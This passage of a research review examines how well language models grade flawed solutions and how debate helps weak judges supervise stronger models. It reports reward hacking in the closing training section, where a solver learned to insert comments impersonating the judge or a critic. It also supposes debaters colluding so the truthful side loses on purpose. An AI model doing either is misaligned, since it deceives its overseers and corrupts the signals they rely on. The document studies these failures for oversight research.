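|---|---|---|
| Solving the problems | 94.7 or above | 80.8 |
| Grading sound solutions | 90.5 to 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Grading wrong answers with faulty reasoning | 97.4 or above | 80.3 |
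| Grading right answers with broken reasoning | 25.2 to 83.4 | 74.5 |

On the last task, o1 scored 25.2%, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. Sun and colleagues call the drop from solving to grading a production-evaluation gap. The gap was 6.3 points for people and at least 11 for every model. People spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more tokens grading the broken solutions than solving the problems.

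Models trained to check steps still missed many flaws. Three process reward models and Jev, the decision model, scored between 41.6% and 67.8% on the broken solutions. The best, a Qwen process reward model with 7 billion parameters, caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps, and it rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is training labels that rate a step by whether sampled continuations from it reach the right answer. If a solution skips a step, a strong model will fill the gap and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step gets a high label.

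To see how the reasoning models went wrong as graders, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 sort the models' chains of thought, or summaries of them. Many graders solved the problem first and then looked for their own answer in the solution. Others followed the steps but excused the flaws they noticed. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the omission, assumed that the student had done the subtraction mentally and gave full marks. Totals based on this sorting call for caution, because Haiku agreed with the researchers' own sorting in only about three-quarters of 100 cases.

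### Which flaws make a solution invalid

Many teachers would make the same decision about Henry as DeepSeek-R1. The answer follows from the facts in the question, and the missing step is a single subtraction. Mathematicians leave out larger steps in published proofs. Shuffled steps are a similar case. In one shuffled solution, the line 22 + 11 = 33 comes before the lines that work out 22 and 11, but every line is true and a reader can put them back in order. GPT-5.4 gave the solution full marks, commenting that the order was "not ideal" but hid no real logical flaw.

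The graders' instructions included a worked example that gives a shuffled solution 1 out of 3 because the order shows "a significant error in reasoning". A model that gives a shuffled solution 3 has therefore failed to apply the rubric, but this doesn't show that the model can't tell which conclusions follow from which premises.

Shuffled and shortened solutions make up 487 of the 1,001 flawed solutions. A judge that passed all of them and caught every other flaw would score 51.3%, almost exactly GPT-5's result, although GPT-5 may have made different errors. Leniency toward these solutions can't fully explain o1's result, because o1 gave full marks to about 749 solutions. Even if it passed every shuffled or shortened one, it also passed at least about 262 of the 514 with a missing fact or a circular argument.

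Solutions that invent a missing fact are the clearest cases, because no reader can recover the fact from the question. Some circular solutions are less clear. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" but also states that 20 is the only number of trucks that, together with twice as many cars, makes 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, writing out the equation $t + 2t = 60$ for the student. That was generous, but the solution had most of a proof, since it stated the right condition and named the number that meets it. The circular solution to Maya's problem is worse because it never uses the number of items she bought.

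The comparison with people also needs care because they were given only problems from GSM8K, which is easier than MATH and on which the models also graded better. Like the models, people tended to accept solutions with missing steps, and their grading of these was close to chance. The gap between their solving and grading was small partly because they solved only 80.8% of the problems, while the models solved nearly all of theirs. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded both sound and broken solutions more accurately than the participants did, even though the models' problems included harder ones. The participants were slightly worse at grading broken solutions than at solving problems, although Sun and colleagues start from research suggesting that people evaluate reasoning better than they produce it.

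### How the right answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues believe that a correct answer biases the grader. The wrong-answer control set can't establish this, because its solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as an arithmetic error or a wrong formula, rather than shuffled or missing steps, so the two sets differ in the kind of flaw as well as in the answer. To isolate the answer's effect, the researchers examined the activations of four open models, GPT-OSS-20B and three Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, which now judged solutions simply as correct or incorrect.

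The researchers first trained a probe on each model's activations at the end of a solution, just before the model graded it, using valid solutions that the model then passed and invalid ones that it then rejected. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but it was right less than half the time on invalid solutions that the model passed. The researchers infer that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

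That inference may not hold, because the probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the reasoning was sound. The two always matched in its training examples. A second probe avoids this problem because its training examples included broken solutions that the model passed. For GPT-OSS-20B, it still did little better than chance on such solutions.

The results look different when broken down by flaw. For each flaw, the table shows the percentage of broken solutions that each model rejected and the percentage that a probe trained on all three groups identified.

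| Model | Shuffled: rejected | Shuffled: probe | Missing step: rejected | Missing step: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.8 | 84.0 | 41.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 | 84.1 | 13.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0 | 92.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |

A probe of the models' activations could usually tell shuffled solutions from orderly ones, even when the model had judged the solution correct. This is consistent with the models noticing the disorder and considering it harmless, as GPT-5.4 did in writing. When facts were missing, the probe was never more than 5 points better than the models' verdicts, so the models seem to have overlooked the flaw.

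The next experiment tested whether the model's activations at the final answer affect its verdict. The researchers took flawed solutions that a model had graded as correct and added 1 to the final answer, so that 20 became 21. They ran the model on the altered text and saved its activations at the answer. Then they had the model grade the original text with the saved activations substituted at the answer. When they did this in every layer, between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts changed from correct to incorrect. Editing the answer in the text alone had a similar effect.

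This shows that the answer influences the verdict, but a good grader would also fail a solution with a wrong answer, whatever its reasoning. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B first passed an empty argument about simplifying an algebraic expression. After the answer was replaced, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and still made no complaint about the argument. The experiment doesn't show that the right answer had kept the model from noticing the flaw. It would show that only if the model began objecting to the reasoning itself once the answer was wrong.

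The verdicts that didn't change are more worrying. When the researchers edited the answer in the text so that both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, GPT-OSS-20B still accepted about 30% of these solutions and Qwen3-4B about half. These are small models, and they had already wrongly accepted these solutions once, so the rates would be lower on a fresh sample.

### Grading proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer, so a grader can't check a solution by comparing answers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge model-written olympiad proofs that human experts had already marked. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

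Those scores are far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the mathematics is much harder than Henry's bicycle trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy on Sun and colleagues' sound and broken solutions is between 84.7% and 87.8%, about the same as on the olympiad proofs. The prompts and settings differed, so the match may be partly luck. Still, many of the errors on school problems more likely reflect a looser standard for what counts as a flaw than difficulty following the mathematics. If the mathematics were the difficulty, school problems should have been much easier to grade.

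The olympiad graders had some of the same habits. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a proof's bad inference and approved it, or invented a missing justification instead of reporting the gap. A stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking made the models accept very few flawed proofs, but it also made them reject many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%.

Naik and colleagues then had a coding agent search for better prompts. With one set of twelve, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified 137 of 140 errors under at least one prompt, and 108 under the strictest single prompt. One prompt made use of the model's gap-filling habit by telling it to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. So the model could usually find the flaw, but which flaws it reported depended heavily on what it was told to look for. Catching an error under one prompt in twelve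 is an easy standard, since some of these prompts also led the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second set of prompts, combined by voting, struck a better balance between catching errors and accepting correct proofs, and raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy on one collection of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%.

Awarding partial credit is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions marked out of 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which counts a four-mark difference sixteen times as much as a one-mark difference. Two human experts agreed at 0.76. Every model tested scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without either.

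Most of the models examined in detail were too generous. Even with the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave on average between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Graders who find the planted error can still disagree about how many marks to deduct for it, and the experts gave identical marks only 58% of the time. But the experts' marks were usually within a point of each other, so such disagreement doesn't explain an average excess of two marks.

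### Whether producing and evaluating are one ability

Among Sun and colleagues' nine models, success at solving problems doesn't predict success at grading solutions well, though it would if reasoning were a single ability. o1 and Claude Fable 5 each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but their scores on the broken solutions differ by 58 points. A proof that settles an open problem is therefore strong evidence that a model can solve problems, but much weaker evidence that it can tell valid steps from invalid ones, which needs separate tests.

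The two abilities are still related. Liu and colleagues found that, across models, better reasoners tend to be better judges. Producing a long argument also involves some evaluation, because a model that could not recognise any of its own bad steps would rarely finish a proof thousands of steps long.

Part of the gap comes from the grader's standard, which prompting alone can shift. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on final answers encourages models to confirm answers instead of checking steps, but they did not test this. Solving and grading also call for different responses to a missing step, since a solver should fill it in and a grader should report it. DeepSeek-R1 supplied Henry's missing subtraction, which would have been right if it had been solving the problem.

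## What debates before a weaker judge show

A grader that misses a flaw may still recognise it once someone points it out, and debate gives a second model a reason to point it out. Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 for work that people can't check themselves, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experiments.

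In a debate experiment, researchers score only the judge, so what the experiment shows about the debaters' reasoning depends on what the debate is compared with.

### What each comparison isolates

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the main formats on nine sets of questions with two possible answers each. In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, such as 4 notebooks or 5 in Maya's problem, and picks one. This measures what the judge knows or can work out alone.

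In consultancy, the researchers tell a stronger model, the consultant, which answer to argue for. They run every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer scores exactly 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer, so a judge that always accepts it scores as well as the consultant does. On text-only questions with no hidden source, such a judge would have scored 84% without evaluating anything.

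In debate, both debaters are copies of the stronger model. In each of three rounds, both write an argument after reading the earlier rounds. After the last round, the judge decides from the transcript. The judge never sees the private chain of thought that each debater writes before its argument.

Comparing debate with direct answering shows how the arguments affect the judge's accuracy, and comparing it with consultancy shows the effect of adding an opponent. If a judge scored 70% alone, 60% with a consultant and 68% after a debate, debate would beat consultancy but still leave the judge worse off than with no help. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

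Better reasoning by the debaters is only one possible cause of a judge's higher score. If the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, the judge may learn what the text says from their quotations. The judge may also have known the answer already, so experiments need to record its score before the debate or when it answers directly.

Persuasion is harder to rule out as an explanation. A debater's persuasive skill raises the judge's accuracy only if it helps the true answer more than the false one, either because the truth is easier to defend or because the models are poor liars. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped the one defending the wrong answer. A judge could then do well just by noticing which side argued less forcefully.

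### Gains that depend on a hidden text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw little more than the passages the debaters quoted. Kenton and colleagues report that Parrish and others (2022) tested one- and two-turn debates between people and found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and others found that debate made judges more accurate when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that the judges' mistakes in consultancy often occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and others (2024) then found that debate between language models also improved accuracy, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters became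 more persuasive. When they tested questions without a hidden text, using the same model as debater and judge, debate did no better than direct answering.

Kenton and colleagues tested this difference more widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four judges: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Three of the nine question sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see. On these, debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except Gemma, the weakest. But every judge did best when it was given the article, so debate was only a partial substitute for the source.

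Five other sets, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, had no source text hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but its results were mixed compared with direct answering. It made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging debates between copies of itself. One round of argument worked about as well as three. Letting the judge write its own chain of thought didn't help and sometimes did harm, perhaps because weak judges then ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

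The opponent made the most difference when the stronger model had itself chosen the wrong answer. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges then rejected the first debater's wrong answers much more often, but also accepted slightly fewer of its right ones. An opponent can evidently give judges reasons for doubt that they would not have found alone.

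### Critics that are free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both the hidden text and the assigned sides in their four-step version of debate.

1. A proposer writes a solution to the problem.
2. A critic, which is the same model, reads the solution and states whether it agrees and why.
3. Proposer and critic write two rounds of speeches.
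4. A weaker judge, which sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, decides whether the solution is correct.

A debate without the critic becomes open consultancy. If the speeches are removed instead, the judge sees the solution, either alone or with the critic's opening.

The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In all five pairings of models, the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems. The difference was largest on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

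Most of the proposers' solutions were correct, so a judge could get a respectable accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. Let $a$ be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $d$ the number of wrong ones it rejects, $b$ the number of wrong ones it accepts and $c$ the number of correct ones it rejects. Then

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+b+c} + \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}\right)$$

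If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%. (ProcessBench's $F_1$ combines the two kinds of error differently.)

The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage. The figures come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post in which Elasky and colleagues updated their results in June 2026.

| Debater and judge | Task | Bare solution | Consultancy | Opening critique only | Full debate |
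|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16. Comparing debate with the bare solution shows the same split between pairings, so a poor consultancy baseline doesn't explain the split.

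One commenter on the post suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate and asked for plain accuracy. Debate's gains in accuracy were smaller than in macro-F1, at 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing, but still well beyond chance. They came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of its verdicts in consultancy and 8.3% in debate.

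Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening. In the three pairings that improved, adding the speeches to it left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Extra text or computing alone didn't produce the benefit either. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. The larger Qwen pairing did not do significantly better than with one consultant, and the smaller one did worse.

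The same commenter objected that this was less a debate than "a scaffolded grader", because the critic could agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format isn't adversarial. Their result shows that a stronger model's independent check can help a weaker grader, which is a more modest claim than Irving's that truth has the advantage when two debaters compete to win.

The post also reports three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat consultancy in two of them. In one of those two, however, debate did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. GPT-OSS-20B scored 75.0 from the solution alone, 68.2 with a consultant and 74.6 after a debate, so the consultant had misled the judge and the critic only undid that effect.

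### Whether the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's statement instead of just summarising it.

One of the programming tasks shows how this can work. It asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. With three nodes, the smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below 3. From the bare solution, the judge reran the examples in the problem statement, found nothing wrong and passed the program. In the debate, the critic argued from the smallest possible sum. The judge worked this sum out again, then tried three nodes with a sum of 3, a case that neither debater had run, and found the error. (The critic was not especially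 careful either, since its opening had accepted a sum of 2 for two nodes, where the minimum is 3.)

The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of verdicts to see how often judges checked for themselves. In the three pairings that improved, judges did some of their own checking in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and full debate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share was 82% in consultancy and 31% after a debate. For Qwen3-4B, it was 67% in consultancy and 53% after a debate. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic to check when one was present.

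But no person has checked Claude's labels, and other results suggest that the better judges also copied the critic. A judge that always adopted the critic's verdict would have the same macro-F1 as the critic. In all three pairings that improved, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The post reports that Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping".

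On that reading, the first condition explains most of the results. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions, so copying it could not have helped. Both conditions failed together in these pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that fails to check would gain nothing from a good critique. The experiment also had only five pairings, and the three that improved involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues describe the rule as a hypothesis that fits their data.

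A further test shows that the gain from debate depends heavily on the judge. The researchers kept the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts and replaced only the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The score after a debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, but the score in consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler prompt as well it was 1.9, which is within chance. The debaters' speeches were identical throughout, so their reasoning can't explain why the gain shrank. A researcher who had run only the last version would have reported that debate doesn't help, but the new judge was good enough to manage without the critic.

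### People and models as judges

People might use arguments differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both as judges on 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

To test whether debate could correct a mistaken belief, the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each judge chose between two specific statements like this one, read a debate about them and chose again.

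The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant change ($p = 0.028$ after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although participants became more confident.

The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few people, the final score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The group's first score was also unusually low, and if that was partly bad luck, some of the rise would have happened anyway when people answered a second time. The figures also don't establish that debate beats consultancy, because the 9-point difference between the two final scores has a margin of error of around 15 points.

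Two other groups make the gain more credible. They read debates of the same kind before discussing them, one group with other people and the other with two language models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, though neither change was significant on its own. Across all three groups, with group sizes inferred from the percentages, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59% among 324 people. Debate therefore probably helped, by about 10 points instead of 16. Discussing the debates afterwards added little to accuracy.

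Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate affected beliefs beyond the one debated, by having some participants read a debate on one statement and then answer a question about another on the same topic. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the group that answered about the debated statement, but not significantly better than guessing. Among judges who had read a debate, those who were more confident were more accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the roughly one quarter who were at least 85% confident.

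Results for the model judges varied. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change.

Apart from Gemma, all these models were more accurate than the people both before and after the debates, although the paper's title suggests that people are the better judges. The models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so the debates gave them little new information and could still mislead them. A smaller gain doesn't show worse judgment when the judge starts at 93% accuracy, as Gemini 3 Flash did.

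The people actually held their beliefs, but the researchers wrote the models' false beliefs into their instructions, so the models were playing a role. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results don't show much about how well the models weighed the arguments. Their instructions told them to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could follow the first instruction while fully understanding the argument against its position.

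Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat better than the judge, but not so much better that the judge can't follow them. This fits the results of Kenton and colleagues, where the weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters both lost accuracy. It fits the human judges less easily, since they improved even though Carro and colleagues presume they were the furthest behind the debaters. The human judges may have been able to follow the debates because the speeches were 100 words long and about facts.

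### Judges who already trust the model

In practice, a supervisor often knows that the system is usually right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* acknowledges that it did not test this kind of prior view, since its judges began each debate with no strong opinion. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who could see a model's answer and knew that it was usually but not always correct.

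A reanalysis of an influential study, Bowman and others (2022), weakens its evidence that people can cross-examine a language model and catch its mistakes. The study had found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. But on the factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong answer, and people did best when they asked the model nothing.

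Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler strategy, in which people answer when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. If someone knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 75% of the rest right, the pair will score $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.75 = 0.825$, better than either alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. As models improve, the person will less often know something the model doesn't, and the strategy will amount to always deferring to the model. Conversation lengths don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers.

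The next experiment involved 192 people and questions that most of them could not answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its answers. Those who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, researched it online and gave the probability that it was right. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer. The list did not help overall. Recchia and colleagues report that people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even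 when those answers were wrong.

Trusting a system that is usually right is sensible on average, but an overseer is there to catch the exceptions, and in those cases the research made people more confident in a mistake. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), therefore recommends testing whether more time or computing helps when the judge starts out wrong. Carro and colleagues partly did this by balancing true and false beliefs, but their judges didn't know which side the model itself favoured. Recchia's experiments did not include multi-turn debates, which are the subject of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, 2026).

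### Widening the gap

Debate is meant for models far more capable than their judges, so researchers also want to know what happens as the gap grows. They often measure ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess and score each player based on wins and losses. On the usual scale, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games for every one they lose.

Kenton and colleagues rated their debaters by how often they persuaded a judge. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate judgments. The gain in accuracy was clearest on questions about an article that the judge couldn't see, where the judge depended on the debaters for information. On other questions, accuracy was much the same whether the debaters were strong or weak.

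In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and others compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and the system it oversees: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a backdoor in a program, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given Elo gap, but its chances fell in every contest as the other system's Elo advantage grew.

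The debates used questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. A more capable judge judged more accurately, but more capable debaters did not fool it more often. Engels and others expected this because the debaters oppose each other, so a gain in skill goes to both sides and may largely cancel out. This makes judge accuracy a poor measure of the debaters' skill. The result also depends on both debaters trying to win. Two copies of a model that preferred to mislead the judge could agree that the one arguing for the truth would lose on purpose.

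None of these experiments used debaters as capable as the systems that solved open problems in 2026. A judge who can't follow a thousand-step proof may not be able to follow the objection to it either. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* raises the possibility that, on some questions, both debaters will do best by making arguments too complex for the judge, and the debate will end in a stalemate.

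### What a verdict shows about the debaters

A judge can reject a good argument. In one programming task from Elasky and colleagues, the correct output for an input of 0 is 1, but the proposer's program prints 4. The critic pointed to this case, although it wrongly gave the program's output as 0. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge declared the critic wrong with a confidence of 0.99. This was recorded as a failure of the debate, even though the critic had found a real bug.

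Judges sometimes overrule a sound defence too. In another case the program was correct and both debaters had explained it properly, but the judge quoted one line and claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevents that.

Critics make similar mistakes. One traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that reduces a counter and concluded that it printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its trace. Depending on the pairing, the critic wrongly rejected a correct program in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates, but a correct puzzle solution in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues think that a false trace can easily seem plausible to a judge who can't run the program, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

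The answer key can also be wrong. In earlier experiments on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges had seemed to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and the last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the benchmark's test counted only nine as correct. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, so the test marked all three wrong. An automated review found a problem of some kind in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

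A judge may reach the correct verdict even when nobody has checked the argument behind it. In a pilot on mathematics problems, a proposer claimed, without a full proof, that a ratio is largest when the sequence decreases by equal steps. The critic accepted the claim and moved on to the arithmetic. The final number was right, so a judge who agreed would have been marked correct, much like the graders that passed flawed solutions with correct answers.

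The transcripts are therefore better evidence about the debaters than the judge's score is, and some of the arguments in them can be checked without a judge. Anyone can run the first program on 0 and see that it doesn't print 1. To measure a critic's reasoning, a researcher could run every counterexample it offers and count how many expose a real fault. The critic that GPT-OSS-20B dismissed would then get credit for finding the input but lose some for misstating the output.

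## What training with different rewards shows

Irving and others proposed debate as a training method, with the judge's verdict as the debaters' reward. Researchers can also use training as an experiment, by training copies of one model on the same problems, changing only the reward, and checking the results against an answer key. If the reward rises but accuracy doesn't, the likely cause is reward hacking.

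### Three rewards for one model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran this experiment at Google DeepMind and reported it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts supply the reward. Every run started from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used problems similar to those in AIME, but the method of rewarding solutions differed between runs.

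- In the baseline, a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- In debate, a critic wrote an objection before the judge voted. The same model learned both parts. If the solver earned $r$, the critic earned $1-r$.
- With a verifiable reward, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer.

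The judge stayed fixed during training. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained did at first, but that model soon overtook it.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues track the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

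$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

As in macro-F1, the judge accepts $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right answers and $d$ wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right early in training, and the judge accepts 60 of them along with 10 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.70 and the coefficient is 0.52. Later, 65 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 64 of them along with 30 wrong ones. The average reward has risen to 0.94, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.26.

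In the baseline runs, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Pan and colleagues describe the general problem that training moves a model towards outputs unlike any its scorer has learned to assess.

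Under debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues summarise the benefit as the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the baseline and the verifiable reward that debate makes up:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 0.45$$

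This 45% is a rough figure. By the paper's statistics, the 2.1-point lead has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this margin is too small, because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The 77.3% comes from a single run.

The trend after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key would see the reward rising but not the baseline's accuracy falling. Debate's accuracy levelled off instead. Slower training may explain part of this, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they can't rule that out. In preliminary runs, however, a critic that did not learn gave no advantage over the baseline, which suggests that training the critic contributed.

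Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its thinking and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. The solver then learned to exploit this judge sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the normal judge.

### What the critic learned

The judge ruled only on the final answer. A critic that exposed the circularity in Maya's solution should therefore lose, because its answer, 4, is right. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who sees a flaw still has to work out whether the answer is still right, which is harder than recognising the flaw. The gain in accuracy shows that the solver got more answers right, but not that its arguments improved.

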